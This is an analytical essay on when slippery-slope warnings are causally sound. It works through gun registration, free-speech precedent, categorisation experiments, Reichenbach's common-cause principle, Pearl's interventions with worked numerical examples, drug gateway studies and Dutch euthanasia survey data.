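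To test whether gun registration increases support for confiscation, a researcher could measure support before and after registration and compare the change with that in similar places without registration. If support rose equally in both, the cause was probably something else. If it fell where registration was introduced, the law may have provoked a backlash. The researcher could also ask people for their reasons, since some may now support confiscation because of a recent mass shooting rather than the register.

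Small changes can also add up because each seems too minor to oppose. A busy voter may ignore gun registration, then a fee, then a limit on the number of guns, and eventually face something close to confiscation. This explanation would be convincing if each measure passed with little attention while polls showed strong opposition to the whole package, but much less so if organised opponents fought every measure, as the National Rifle Association has reason to do. Volokh thinks one job of such groups is to warn people about small steps, though they risk looking extreme by doing so.

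Registration might also shift political power. If the procedure is burdensome, fewer people may buy guns, and non-owners are more likely than owners to support confiscation. This step needs evidence that ownership would fall far enough to affect the political outcome. Suppose that 40 per cent of voters own guns, and that 20 per cent of owners and 60 per cent of non-owners support confiscation. Total support is then 44 per cent, and ownership would have to fall below 25 per cent before a majority supported confiscation. This calculation assumes that people deterred from buying a gun adopt the opinions of other non-owners, but someone who finds the paperwork tiresome may still think that people have a right to own guns. Registration could even increase owners' influence by giving them a reason to vote.

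Political momentum should work faster. A victory on registration could make supporters of gun control look like the winning side, making legislators, donors and activists more willing to help with the next campaign. Donations and legislators' votes would have to shift toward gun control soon after the victory, before registration had time to affect gun ownership. If supporters lose interest after winning, or their opponents raise more money than before, momentum is making further gun control less likely.

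A campaigner's stated plans are good evidence that somebody would push for the next step, but much weaker evidence that they would succeed. Pete Shields, the founder of Handgun Control, Inc., described registration as a preliminary step towards confiscation. Volokh thinks it can be sensible to be suspicious of small proposals from groups with larger aims, but he also notes that Shields did not explain exactly how registration would lead to confiscation.

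### Vague rules and shared theories

Judges and officials usually have to justify their decisions, and people can still use the justification after the case is over. Rizzo and Whitman explain slippery slopes in terms of decisions, the rules they follow, and the theories people use to defend those rules. A theory identifies which features of a case matter. For example, a rule might say that a driver who hits another car from behind must pay for the damage. The rule depends on the cars' positions, not their colour or the time of day. One theory that could justify this is that the law should prevent accidents cheaply, since the driver behind is better able to avoid the collision. Someone who accepts that theory will also apply it to accidents that the rule doesn't cover.

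The theory also determines which cases look similar. Rizzo and Whitman point out that an orange resembles a banana and a banana resembles a cigar, but the two comparisons use different features, so an orange doesn't resemble a cigar. A speaker who predicts that people will extend a decision to "similar" cases therefore has to name the similarity and show that later decision-makers will care about it.

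Their main example is the village of Skokie, Illinois, which tried to stop a Nazi group from demonstrating in uniform outside the village hall. The village had made it an offence to spread material that promoted racial or religious hatred. In *Collin v. Smith*, a federal appeals court struck the ordinance down. The judges reasoned that if "psychic trauma" to people such as Holocaust survivors could justify an exception to free speech, then anger, unrest or mere dispute might justify further ones. "Psychic trauma" is a vague phrase, so later judges could apply it to milder distress. The theory that emotional harm to an audience can justify a ban also covers a great deal of speech. A ruling that depended on the special position of Holocaust survivors would have been harder to extend.

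Lister (2006), in *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope*, shows how precedent can produce a result that no judge wanted. In his model, Judge Anna and Judge Bob must respect each other's decisions but disagree about principles. Anna lets Skokie ban Nazi uniforms on the principle that speech may not cause severe trauma. She thinks the principle goes no further, while Bob would have allowed no ban. When the next case reaches Bob, he has to accept Anna's principle, but he honestly believes that it also covers speech that makes people angry. He therefore upholds a broader ban, which Anna thinks goes too far and he himself thinks is wrong.

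Court records can help to test such a link because judges cite the decisions they rely on. Lister's example begins with *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on contraceptive use by married couples. Three justices expressly denied that the decision had broader implications. In 1972 the court relied on it to extend the right to unmarried couples, and in *Lawrence v. Texas* the court later used it as the starting point for striking down laws against homosexual sodomy. These citations are better evidence that one decision led to the next than the order of events alone. But judges cite whatever supports their conclusion, and they might have reached the same conclusion without *Griswold*. Lister claims only that *Lawrence* might have come later without it.

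A clear rule can stop such extensions even if the exact limit it sets is a little arbitrary. Lister uses the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's example of a rule that juries must have at least six people. Someone who predicts a slide from six jurors to one has to explain why people would stop agreeing that there must be a minimum.

### Experiments on widening a category

If people extend decisions to similar cases, an experiment should be able to show it. Adam Corner, first author of the 2011 paper on the psychology of slippery slopes, describes three such experiments in his doctoral thesis, *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation* (2008). In the experiment on Finnish wildlife, all 60 participants, who were psychology students, learned that locations with 114 and 149 large animal species had failed to earn protected status, and that locations with 224 and 259 had earned it.

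Half the students decided whether the location with 179 species should qualify. When the comparison location had 194 species, 11 out of 15 said yes. When it had 218, none of the 15 did. The other students rated an argument that protecting the comparison location would lead to protecting the one with 179 species. Their average rating was 4.0 when the comparison had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218.

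The next experiment showed the change within individuals. Forty students learned that a location with 218 species qualified, then decided whether the location with 179 species did too. Only a minority accepted it. They then learned that a location with 194 species also qualified and decided again, and half accepted it. Nobody changed from yes to no.

The students may have assumed that the Finnish government had a fixed threshold and used the examples to estimate it, so these results don't necessarily show that a boundary moved. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest location known to have failed, with 149 species, and the lowest known to have qualified. The chance that 179 species is enough is then 30/45, or about 0.67, if the lowest qualifying location had 194 species, and 30/69, or about 0.43, if it had 218. Sensible guesses about a fixed rule would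 therefore produce the same pattern, whereas in a real slippery slope the first decision has to change what people later accept.

The third experiment comes closer to a policy decision. Fifty-two students read about Sotherby Island, whose inhabitants were sorting crimes into those punishable by less than 20 years in prison and those punishable by 20 years or more. Burglary and arson were already in the lower category, and manslaughter, rape and murder were in the higher one. The students rated, from 0 to 10, an argument that putting another kind of assault in the lower category would lead to assault with a gun being put there too. The average rating was 5.02 when the other kind was assault with a knife and 2.66 when it was assault without a weapon.

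The students then learned that the islanders had put the other crime in the lower category, and rated whether assault with a gun should go there too. The average rating was 5.18 in the knife group and 3.80 in the unarmed assault group. Similarity raised the ratings, but even the knife group's average was close to the middle of the scale.

Corner and colleagues reported the same general pattern in 2011 and added a correlational experiment. Participants' confidence in their classifications predicted how strong they found a slippery-slope argument, and the relationship varied with the similarity between the two ends of the slope. These findings support similarity as one mechanism, mainly for arguments about precedent. Corner's thesis treats causal slopes separately, so the experiments don't show whether a gun register would make confiscation easier.

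Later researchers have mostly studied other questions. Haigh, Wood and Stewart, in *Slippery slope arguments imply opposition to change*, studied what people infer about a speaker's attitudes from such arguments. Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro (2023), in *On the Highway to Hell*, found across four studies that people expect someone who commits one immoral act to behave worse afterwards. They do not claim that this expectation is accurate. *And the next thing you know* (2025) describes only a few lines of empirical research on the psychology of slippery-slope thinking. The evidence that one decision widens a category therefore comes largely from small groups of students judging invented cases.

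### The objection that we can draw the line later

Even when a mechanism is plausible, a supporter of the first step can reply that if we can tell A from B today, we will still be able to tomorrow, so we should accept A and refuse B when somebody proposes it. Rizzo and Whitman call this the automaton objection, because people who give the warning seem to treat future decision-makers as machines that cannot resist doing the wrong thing.

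Volokh answers that different people will make the later decision, so "we" does not refer to the same group both times. Even a minority who would draw the line elsewhere can decide a close vote. In the marijuana example, the moderates know exactly where they want to stop, but they lose 70 to 30.

This reply is good, but it doesn't show that the others will choose B. The speaker still has to say who they are and what would lead them to that choice. The reply is weaker when a stopping point limits what the others can choose. Volokh suggests, for example, that a constitutional right to own guns could make people more willing to accept registration, because they would have less reason to fear confiscation. The reply also doesn't apply to a person like Bob, who will decide about the later drinks himself. If the objection fails in his case, it fails because drinking weakens his ability to keep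 to his decision.

Douglas (2010) argues in *Intertemporal Disagreement and Empirical Slippery Slope Arguments* that showing A would lead to B can weaken the claim that B is bad. Suppose allowing A really would lead our descendants to choose B. Their choice is some evidence that they believe B is right. Having lived with A, they may also know more than we do about its risks and benefits. Their belief is then some evidence that B really is right, and perhaps that we should be willing to bring it about.

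Douglas gives the example of a preacher who opposed the abolition of slavery in the United States because it might lead to Black governors, legislators and judges. If the preacher had good reason to expect this, he also had some reason to ask whether later generations would be right to accept it. Douglas thinks the same doubt applies to the argument that gene therapy for diseases will lead to genetic enhancement of healthy people, because it is far from obvious that enhancement is wrong.

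He allows two exceptions. First, the final outcome may be so clearly wrong that later approval could not justify it, as with involuntary euthanasia. Second, the first step may damage people's judgement or their ability to act on it. For example, a smoker who warns against the first packet can reasonably distrust his future opinion of cigarettes, because nicotine is addictive.

The mechanism therefore matters for judging the outcome as well as for predicting it. Douglas's point is weak in the marijuana example, because 60 per cent of voters still prefer no ban to the harsh ban they end up with. It is also weak if the later step passes because nobody was paying attention. It is strongest when people change their minds after seeing how the first step worked. Voters' acceptance of permanent camera archives is a reason to reconsider the original objection if they accept them because the archives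 have solved crimes without any abuse, but not if they have only stopped noticing the cameras.

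## Checking whether a common cause drives both steps

A mechanism can be real and still explain little of what happens, because the later step might have come even if opponents had blocked the first. Volokh left out case studies because of this difficulty, but he would like someone to attempt them for police surveillance, income tax rates, public smoking bans and other areas of law. The legal scholar Eric Talley, whom he cites, met a similar difficulty with rules that spread from court to court. Each court may have followed the one before, or a change in society may have led them all to adopt the rule.

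Princeton's earlier action against cigarette machines may have made its smoking ban easier to pass. Or a growing dislike of smoking among Princeton residents may have led to both measures. In that case, defeating the action against the machines in 1993 would not have prevented a ban around 2000.

### Three structures

Call the first step A, the later step B and some third factor C, and read an arrow as "makes more likely". Three structures could lie behind the sequence in Princeton:

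- A → B, a direct link. Restricting the machines makes the ban easier to pass.
- A ← C → B, a common cause. Dislike of smoking leads to both measures, and the restriction does nothing to bring about the ban.
- C → A → C → B, a loop. Dislike of smoking leads to the restriction, the restriction strengthens the dislike, and the stronger dislike leads to the ban.

A mediator is a factor that the first step changes and that in turn affects a later step. In the loop, the dislike before the restriction is a common cause, and the stronger dislike after it is a mediator. So a judge has to say when C is measured before asking whether it is a common cause or a mediator.

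A mediator between A and B is not necessarily a common cause, because it may not cause A. Emily Jackson, writing about assisted dying, describes an empirical slippery slope as one in which A becomes familiar and routine, so that further steps towards B seem less of a problem. If that familiarity comes only from living with A, refusing A prevents the familiarity.

Some commentators see loops in large social changes. Joyce argues in *The slippery-slope fallacy fallacy* that decriminalising abortion in Britain was part of a wider change in family size, relations between the sexes, and women's education and work. On this account, legal abortion helped bring about those changes, which in turn made abortion more acceptable. This reading is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much of the change would have happened without the law. Political momentum would also be a loop if winning on A strengthens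 the movement that wants both A and B.

### Reichenbach's principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the standard account of common causes in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. Hofer-Szabó quotes his short version in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause". Reichenbach's example is a room in which both lamps suddenly go out. Two bulbs are unlikely to burn out at once by chance, so we look for a blown fuse.

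The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives a more exact version. Suppose that A and B occur together more often than they would by chance:

P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B)

Then A causes B, or B causes A, or some earlier C causes both. If C causes both and neither causes the other, C should meet four conditions:

1. P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
2. P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)
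3. P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
4. P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

The last two conditions mean that C makes each event more likely. The first two mean that once we know whether C is present, learning whether A occurred doesn't change the probability of B. Reichenbach called this screening off. For example, if we already know that air pressure has fallen, a barometer's failure to register the fall doesn't make a storm less likely.

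Another of Reichenbach's examples is a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the encyclopedia entry's version, the food is tainted on 10 per cent of nights. Each actor has a 0.8 chance of falling ill after tainted food and a 0.1 chance otherwise, so each is ill on 17 per cent of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on about 2.9 per cent of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3 per cent.

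If both are ill tonight, the probability that the food was tainted is about 0.88, which is high, but they could still have two unrelated illnesses. In the same way, a country that has taken both A and B may have done so for unrelated reasons, even if most countries that take both do so because of C. The principle explains a pattern across many cases, but it can't show why a particular country took both steps.

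### What can count as a common cause

A proposed common cause has to be something that varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* points out that a factor that is always present cannot produce a correlation. "Politicians always want more power" therefore can't explain why countries with gun registers confiscate guns more often than countries without them, unless politicians want power more in some countries than in others.

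Two trends can also rise together without sharing any cause. The philosopher Elliott Sober noted that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen over the past few centuries, so high values of one go with high values of the other, though nobody supposes they are connected. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, successive years aren't independent samples, because a year with a high sea level usually follows another. Many laws follow this pattern too, since a law passed one year is usually still in force the next. Growth in two kinds of regulation since 1950 is therefore poor evidence of a link between them or a common cause. Comparing many places, or checking whether a sudden change in one kind is followed by a change in the other, gives better evidence.

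A real common cause may also fail to screen off A from B completely. This can happen when a second common cause is unmeasured or the first is measured too crudely. Suppose a pollster records only whether most people in a country dislike smoking. Among the countries where most people do, some will dislike it far more than others, and the countries with stronger dislike will be more likely to have both A and B. A and B will still be correlated within this group, and a careless reader may mistake this correlation for the effect of A.

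Even if C perfectly screens off A from B, it could be their common cause or a step between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* shows that A ← C → B and A → C → B imply the same pattern: A and B are correlated, and the correlation disappears once we know C. So we can't tell which structure is correct from probabilities alone, even with unlimited data. The difference matters for policy because refusing A may prevent B in the second structure but not in the first. Knowing the order of events helps. If C existed before anyone proposed A, then A can't have created it, although A may have strengthened it later.

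### Observing a step and bringing it about

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(B | A) for the probability of B when we observe A, and P(B | do(A)) for its probability when somebody intervenes to bring A about. When we observe A, we also learn about its causes, but an intervention overrides those causes. If somebody pushes a barometer's needle down, for example, we can't infer the weather from its position.

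*Causal Models* illustrates the difference with Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on 20 per cent of days and can't tell when she has it. The deficiency raises her chance of eating a banana from 10 to 90 per cent, and separately raises her chance of a migraine by the same amount. She therefore has a migraine on about 65 per cent of the days when she eats a banana and on only 12 per cent of the others. But if she decides whether to eat one regardless of her potassium level, her chance of a migraine is 26 per cent either way. Giving up bananas would deprive her of a food she enjoys without preventing any migraines.

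A slippery-slope argument recommends an intervention, because it asks people to refuse A. The difference made by the first step is therefore:

P(B | do(A)) − P(B | do(not A))

The observed gap, P(B | A) − P(B | not A), can be larger or smaller.

### A numerical example

Imagine 200 countries. In 100 of them, the public is hostile to private gun ownership. Hostile countries have a 0.8 chance of introducing a gun register (A) and a 0.6 chance of later confiscating guns (B). In the other countries, the chances are 0.2 and 0.1. The register itself has no effect on confiscation. If the countries follow these probabilities exactly, the result is:

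| Public attitude (C) | Register (A) | Countries | Countries that later confiscate guns (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Yes | 80 | 48 |
| Hostile | No | 20 | 12 |
| Not hostile | Yes | 20 | 2 |
| Not hostile | No | 80 | 8 |

Of the 100 countries with a register, 50 confiscate guns, compared with 20 of the 100 without one. So P(B | A) is 0.50, P(B | not A) is 0.20, and the observed gap is 0.30. A campaigner could truthfully say that countries with registers are two and a half times as likely to confiscate guns.

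Suppose that every country had to introduce a register. This wouldn't change anyone's attitude to guns, so 60 of the 100 hostile countries and 10 of the 100 others would confiscate guns, 70 out of 200 in total. If every country had to refuse a register, the total would again be 70. The probability of confiscation is 0.35 either way, so the difference the register makes is zero.

The two calculations give different weights to hostile and non-hostile countries. Of the countries that chose a register, 80 per cent are hostile, so the observed probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. Of all countries, 50 per cent are hostile, so the probability after an intervention is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35.

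A sceptic can go wrong with these numbers too. Half of the countries introduce a register and 35 per cent confiscate guns, so the sceptic multiplies 0.5 by 0.35 and concludes that a country has a 0.175 chance of doing both. But 50 of the 200 countries do both, which is a probability of 0.25. The common cause makes the pair of events more likely than the sceptic thinks, and it makes refusing the register less useful than the campaigner thinks. (Longer chains raise the same problem at every step.)

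Now suppose that a register does raise the probability of confiscation, by 0.1 whatever the public's attitude. Among countries with a register, 56 of the 80 hostile ones and 4 of the other 20 then confiscate guns. The observed probability of confiscation is 0.60 with a register and 0.20 without, a gap of 0.40. If every country had a register, 90 of the 200 would confiscate guns, compared with 70 if none did. The register's effect is therefore 0.10, a quarter of the observed gap.

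### Forecasts and reasons to refuse

A warning can therefore be an accurate forecast without being a good reason to refuse A. In the version where the register has no effect, a gun dealer about to sign a ten-year shop lease in a country that has just introduced a register should use the figure of 0.50, because she wants to know what will probably happen. A voter deciding whether to support the register needs to know how much difference it would make, which is zero.

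The dealer treats the register as evidence that her country is hostile to guns, which raises the probability of hostility from 0.5 to 0.8. Blocking the law doesn't remove that evidence. If a court had struck down the registers in all 100 countries that wanted one, 50 of those countries would still have confiscated guns. A dealer who relaxed after the court's decision and used the figure of 0.20 would be mistaken, because that figure describes countries where most people had never been hostile to guns.

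People who fear confiscation may do better to try to reduce public hostility to gun ownership. In the version where a register adds 0.1 to the risk, refusing it lowers the risk by 0.1, while persuading a hostile public to accept gun ownership would lower it by 0.5. The constitutional right to own guns that Volokh discusses would instead prevent hostility from leading to confiscation, and voters would still be free to have a register. Either remedy might be much harder to achieve than a vote against a register.

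The remedy also has to target something that causes B. Suppose hostility to guns produces large campaigns for registration, and these campaigns lead to registers but have no effect on confiscation. Once we know the size of the campaign, knowing whether there is a register doesn't help us predict confiscation, so the campaign passes Reichenbach's test for screening off. But stopping the campaign wouldn't remove the risk of confiscation, because the hostility would remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a factor can meet all of Reichenbach's conditions without being a common cause.

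Bob, the recovering alcoholic, may be in a similar position. If he has been miserable for months, his misery might make him both accept the drink at the party and start drinking heavily soon afterwards. His counsellor would then be right to see the drink as a bad sign, but would help him little by watching him at the party and ignoring his misery. The drink may also weaken his resolve, in which case he has reason to refuse it too.

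### When refusing the first step changes the cause

The campaigner can reply that a country's hostility to guns can change, and that refusing a register may weaken it. To see how much this loop matters, suppose that in the same 200 countries confiscation depends only on how hostile the public is some years later. All the hostile countries with a register stay hostile, but half of those without one stop being hostile. Of the countries that were not hostile at first, half of those with a register become hostile and none of the others do. As before, the chance of confiscation is 0.6 in countries that are hostile at the later time and 0.1 in those that are not.

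| Structure | P(B given A) | P(B given not A) | Observed gap | Difference made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause only | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Common cause and a direct link | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Loop | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The last two rows have the same observed gap, but refusing the register lowers the chance of confiscation two and a half times as much in the loop as in the other row. Someone who knew only that countries with registers were 40 percentage points more likely to confiscate guns could not tell which of the two rows applied.

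Because of the loop, anyone controlling for C should use hostility to guns as it was before the register changed it. Among countries that were equally hostile before the register, the difference in confiscation is 25 percentage points, which is the correct answer. The difference falls to zero if we instead compare countries that are equally hostile afterwards, because the register leads to confiscation by changing hostility, which this comparison holds constant. Pearl's back-door criterion, a rule for choosing which factors to hold constant, therefore excludes anything that A changes. A study that finds "no effect of the first step once we account for current public opinion" may have held constant an opinion that the first step changed.

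Refusing the register can be worthwhile even if C eventually leads to confiscation anyway, because delay has some value. Suppose the chance of confiscation is 10 per cent a year with a register and 5 per cent without. The chance that it happens within five years is then about 41 per cent with a register and 23 per cent without. Within fifty years, it is over 99 per cent and 92 per cent. "It will happen anyway" is therefore nearly true over fifty years but misleading over five, which is another reason to put a date in the prediction.

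Refusing A can also strengthen C. Volokh notes in passing that a sound analysis should consider whether refusal might have bad consequences, perhaps even B. If many people want something done about gun crime and their legislature rejects even a register, some of them may decide that only confiscation will be enough. A campaigner who appeals to the loop should therefore have evidence that refusal weakens C.

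### When a common cause hides a link

A common cause can make a register look safer than it is, as well as more dangerous. For example, a constitutional right to own guns might make registers more common and confiscation rarer.

Suppose that 100 of the 200 countries have such a right. Each of these has a 0.8 chance of introducing a register, compared with 0.2 for each of the others. Without a register, the chance of confiscation is 0.1 in countries with the right and 0.4 in the others. A register raises that chance by 0.1 in both groups. Of the 100 countries with a register, 26 confiscate guns (16 of the 80 with the right and 10 of the 20 without). Of the 100 countries without a register, 34 confiscate guns. Registers therefore appear to make confiscation less likely, although they make it more likely in both groups.

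So a critic who discounts the warning because some other factor may be involved has to say which way that factor pushes. A causal link can also be hidden without any common cause. *Causal Models* notes that one factor can influence another along two routes that exactly cancel out. For instance, a gun register might make confiscation easier to carry out but also provoke gun owners into voting against it. If the two effects cancelled exactly, the register would make no difference to the chance of confiscation, but it would start to make one if something removed either route.

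### What happened where people refused the first step

We can test for a common cause by checking whether B followed as often in places that refused A as in places that took it. If it did, a common cause becomes more likely and the warning weaker. But places usually refuse A for a reason, which can distort the comparison. In the first table, 80 of the 100 countries without a register had no hostile public, so confiscation was never likely in most of them. Comparing only countries with a hostile public avoids this problem, and 60 per cent of those confiscate guns whether or not they have a register.

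A free decision is not necessarily a clean experiment, because it can still depend on the common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who sets a barometer's dial by hand but freely chooses the setting to match the air pressure. The dial still predicts storms, though it doesn't cause them. Similarly, if a legislature accepts or rejects a register according to the public mood, its decision may predict the next step without causing it.

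Drug researchers have dealt with this problem more thoroughly than legal scholars. The gateway hypothesis holds that using one drug leads people to use another, so it is a causal slippery-slope claim about individuals. The rival explanation, common liability, is that some people are already inclined to use both. *The "Gateway" hypothesis* uses this explanation to argue that young people who use e-cigarettes and later smoke would probably have smoked anyway. Factors that make young people more likely to use either product include having friends or relatives who use them, a taste for risk, and signs of depression or anxiety. There is also evidence of a shared genetic predisposition.

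Because of these factors, the observed gap probably overstates the effect of using e-cigarettes on later smoking, but the effect may not be zero. To support the claim that these young people would have smoked "anyway", a researcher would need to find that those with the same friends, temperament and state of mind smoke about as often whether or not they have used e-cigarettes.

*Cannabis Use during Adolescent Development* reports, from early work by Denise Kandel, that over a quarter of people who went on to illicit drugs had used marijuana, while only 2 to 3 per cent of legal-drug users without marijuana experience went on to illicit drugs. As worded, these figures can't be subtracted to find how much more likely marijuana users were to go on to illicit drugs. The first is a percentage of people who went on to illicit drugs, and the second is a percentage of legal-drug users who hadn't used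 marijuana. The comparison requires the percentage of marijuana users who went on to illicit drugs.

### Trends that began before the first step

A second test is to look at what was happening before A. Suppose that support for confiscating guns rose by two percentage points a year for ten years, and kept rising at the same rate after the country introduced a register. The register probably did little to change opinion, and whatever drove the earlier rise more likely explains the later one. If support had been flat and began to rise only after the register, a direct link or a mediator would be more plausible. If there were a loop, we would expect support to be rising already and then to rise faster after the register.

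The timing of A can make this test misleading. If a mass shooting leads the legislature to create a register within months, support for confiscation will seem to rise sharply when the register is introduced. Monthly polls might show that support had already risen sharply before the vote. Comparing the place with similar ones that have no register helps only if those places also had a similar shooting.

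The trend in opinion also can't rule out every link between the two steps. A register may make confiscation easier without changing anybody's mind. The trend in opinion would then stay the same, and the effect would appear only when a government had to decide whether confiscation was practical.

### Changing the first step while the cause stays the same

The most informative evidence comes from cases in which A changes for reasons unrelated to C. Twin studies can approximate this by comparing someone who used cannabis early with a twin who didn't, which holds much of their family background constant and, for identical twins, nearly all of their genes. *Modulation of the Endocannabinoid System* describes a twin study by Lynskey and colleagues, which found that early cannabis use raised the odds of later cocaine use. Kandel and colleagues answered that other genetic, social and environmental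 factors might still connect the two. The review calls this a refutation, which seems too strong. Twins can have different friends and experiences, so a common cause may remain, but the study did control for several of the most obvious ones.

Another method uses genetic variants that make people more or less likely to start smoking. People inherit these variants more or less at random from their parents, so the variants should have less to do with upbringing than the decision to smoke does. *Using Mendelian randomization to explore the gateway hypothesis* used this method and found evidence that starting to smoke raises the odds of using cannabis. After adjusting for how much people drank, the estimated odds ratio was 1.35 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.25 to 1.46), where 1 would mean no effect. The researchers found no such direct effect of alcohol, though the interval was wide (0.29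 to 1.76). They also tested the reverse direction, because evidence that each drug leads to the other may point to a common risk factor.

So smoking and cannabis use may well share causes, and smoking may still make cannabis use more likely. The genetic method can also mislead, because a variant that makes people fonder of risk could lead them to cigarettes and to cannabis separately. *Causation and Manipulability* gives a simpler example. An experimenter gives patients a drug that does nothing, but they recover because being treated makes them expect to. The experimenter has changed both who takes the drug and who recovers, even though the drug doesn't cause the recovery.

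Politics sometimes comes close to assigning laws at random. If a register passes by one vote in some states and fails by one vote in others, the two groups probably had similar publics beforehand. A court may also impose or forbid a register for reasons unrelated to local opinion. These cases help separate the effect of the law from the effect of the campaign for it. If confiscation becomes equally likely after narrow wins and narrow losses, the law itself makes little difference. The campaign may still have had an effect by changing people's minds, as the patients' expectations did, but voting against the register comes too late to prevent that. Close votes are rare, though, and a handful of them can't reveal a small effect.

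The three structures lead to different expectations:

| Observation | Common cause only | Direct link | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places with the same initial C refuse A | B is as common as where A was accepted | B is less common | C weakens or grows more slowly, and B is less common |
| Trend in C before and after A | Rises before A and continues unchanged | May show no change | Rises before A and then faster |
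| A changes for reasons unrelated to C | B stays as likely | B becomes more or less likely | C changes first, then B |

Often none of this evidence exists, and the judge has only the observed gap. If every likely common cause pushes towards both A and B, the gap is a reasonable upper limit on how much A raises the chance of B. In the numerical example, a campaigner who knew only the gap of 0.40 could say that refusing a register might lower the risk of confiscation by up to 0.40. To claim any particular reduction, the campaigner would need to know how hostile those countries were before they had registers.

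## Comparing the warning with what happened: legal euthanasia

Opponents of legal euthanasia have long predicted that if doctors are allowed to end the lives of patients who ask for it, they will also end the lives of patients who have not asked. Euthanasia is voluntary if the patient requests it, non-voluntary if the patient can't express a wish (because of a coma or advanced dementia, for example), and involuntary if it goes against the wishes of a patient who could have decided. The argument's first step is legalising voluntary euthanasia, and its predicted outcome is a rise in non-voluntary euthanasia. Unlike the gun registers, this case has figures, mostly from the Netherlands.

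### The warning in court

In *Rodriguez v. British Columbia* (1993), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the country's ban on assisted suicide. Justice John Sopinka, writing for the majority, said that according to critics, evidence suggested Dutch doctors were practising involuntary euthanasia "to an increasing degree". He wrote that this trend supported the slippery-slope warning. Lewis (2007), in *The Empirical Slippery Slope from Voluntary to Non-Voluntary Euthanasia*, points out that Sopinka gave no sources. A good source is unlikely to have existed in 1993, because the first Dutch national survey covered 1990 and the next covered 1995, so nobody yet had two figures to compare.

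The US Supreme Court upheld a similar ban in *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997). Chief Justice William Rehnquist cited books by Carlos Gomez and Herbert Hendin, a chapter by the legal scholar John Keown, and a congressional report that relied heavily on Gomez and Hendin. He concluded that Dutch regulation "may not have prevented abuses" of vulnerable people, including severely disabled newborns and elderly people with dementia. Dutch researchers had strongly criticised some of these accounts, and Justice David Souter acknowledged in a separate opinion that the evidence was contested. Even accurate accounts of abuse would not have shown that the Dutch rules caused it, because a rule can fail to prevent a practice without causing it. By then, van der Maas (1996) had also reported that the second Dutch survey showed no signs of an unacceptable increase in end-of-life decisions or of less careful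 decision-making.

### How the surveys count

In the Dutch surveys, researchers sample death certificates and send the doctor responsible for each patient a questionnaire, guaranteeing anonymity. Belgian researchers adopted the same design, and *Age-based disparities in end-of-life decisions in Belgium* describes their questions. The doctor first says whether the death was sudden and unexpected. If it wasn't, the doctor says whether they withheld treatment, increased drugs for pain or other symptoms, or gave, supplied or prescribed drugs with the explicit intention of hastening death. In the last case, the researchers count the death as euthanasia or assisted suicide if the patient had explicitly asked for it, and as life-ending without explicit request if not. The doctor therefore never has to call the act euthanasia or explicitly admit to a crime.

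The Dutch results up to 2015 are below. The ranges Lewis gives for the first three surveys are 95 per cent confidence intervals, which allow for sampling error.

| Survey year | Voluntary euthanasia (% of all deaths) | Life-ending without explicit request (% of all deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.7 (1.4–2.1) | 0.8 (0.6–1.1) |
| 1995 | 2.4 (2.1–2.6) | 0.7 (0.5–0.9) |
| 2001 | 2.6 (2.3–2.8) | 0.7 (0.5–0.9) |
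| 2005 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 2010 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 2015 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

The 0.8 per cent in 1990 was about 1,000 deaths, a number critics have often cited. In over half of these cases, the patient had discussed euthanasia earlier or expressed some wish for it. In the others, the patients were no longer competent to decide. Almost all the patients had only hours or days to live. Doctors used only morphine or a similar drug in 65 per cent of the cases. They used a muscle relaxant in 8 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent of voluntary cases. Lewis suggests that at least some of these deaths would be better classified as resulting from pain relief.

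Misclassification can also go the other way. Van der Heide, Legemaate, Onwuteaka-Philipsen and colleagues (2023), in *Vierde evaluatie Wet toetsing levensbeëindiging op verzoek en hulp bij zelfdoding*, the fourth official evaluation of the Dutch euthanasia act, found that doctors had given more morphine than the symptoms required in 1 per cent of all deaths in 2021, and that these cases were counted as symptom control. That is a larger share of deaths than any of the surveys above classified as life-ending without request. A modest change in how doctors describe their intentions could therefore change the recorded rate of life-ending without request as much as a real change in what they do.

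### A rate before legalisation and a rise after it

Lewis argues that the warning needs evidence that the rate of non-voluntary euthanasia rose after legalisation and that legalisation caused the rise. Critics should also show that voluntary euthanasia is more likely to lead to non-voluntary euthanasia in the Netherlands than in countries that have not legalised euthanasia or assisted suicide.

The Dutch record lacks the first piece of evidence. The Netherlands effectively legalised voluntary euthanasia through court decisions in 1984, six years before the first survey, so nobody knows the earlier rate. Keown tries to fill this gap by arguing that a practice allowed under guidelines is harder to police than a banned one, and that official tolerance of some non-voluntary cases must have weakened doctors' inhibitions. Lewis replies that weaker inhibitions should have led to a gradual rise during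 the 1990s, but the rate stayed flat. This is good evidence against a gradual rise, but it doesn't rule out a jump between 1984 and 1990 that had ended by the first survey.

Neil Gorsuch, who later became a US Supreme Court justice, appeals instead to the law of demand: legalisation lowers the "price" of euthanasia, so there will be more of it. This works well as a prediction about voluntary euthanasia but is less convincing about the non-voluntary kind, since a doctor who can lawfully discuss euthanasia with a patient has less reason to act without asking. The Canadian legal scholar Jocelyn Downie, by contrast, takes the flat rate as a sign that there is no slippery slope. Lewis rejects all three inferences because none of them has a baseline.

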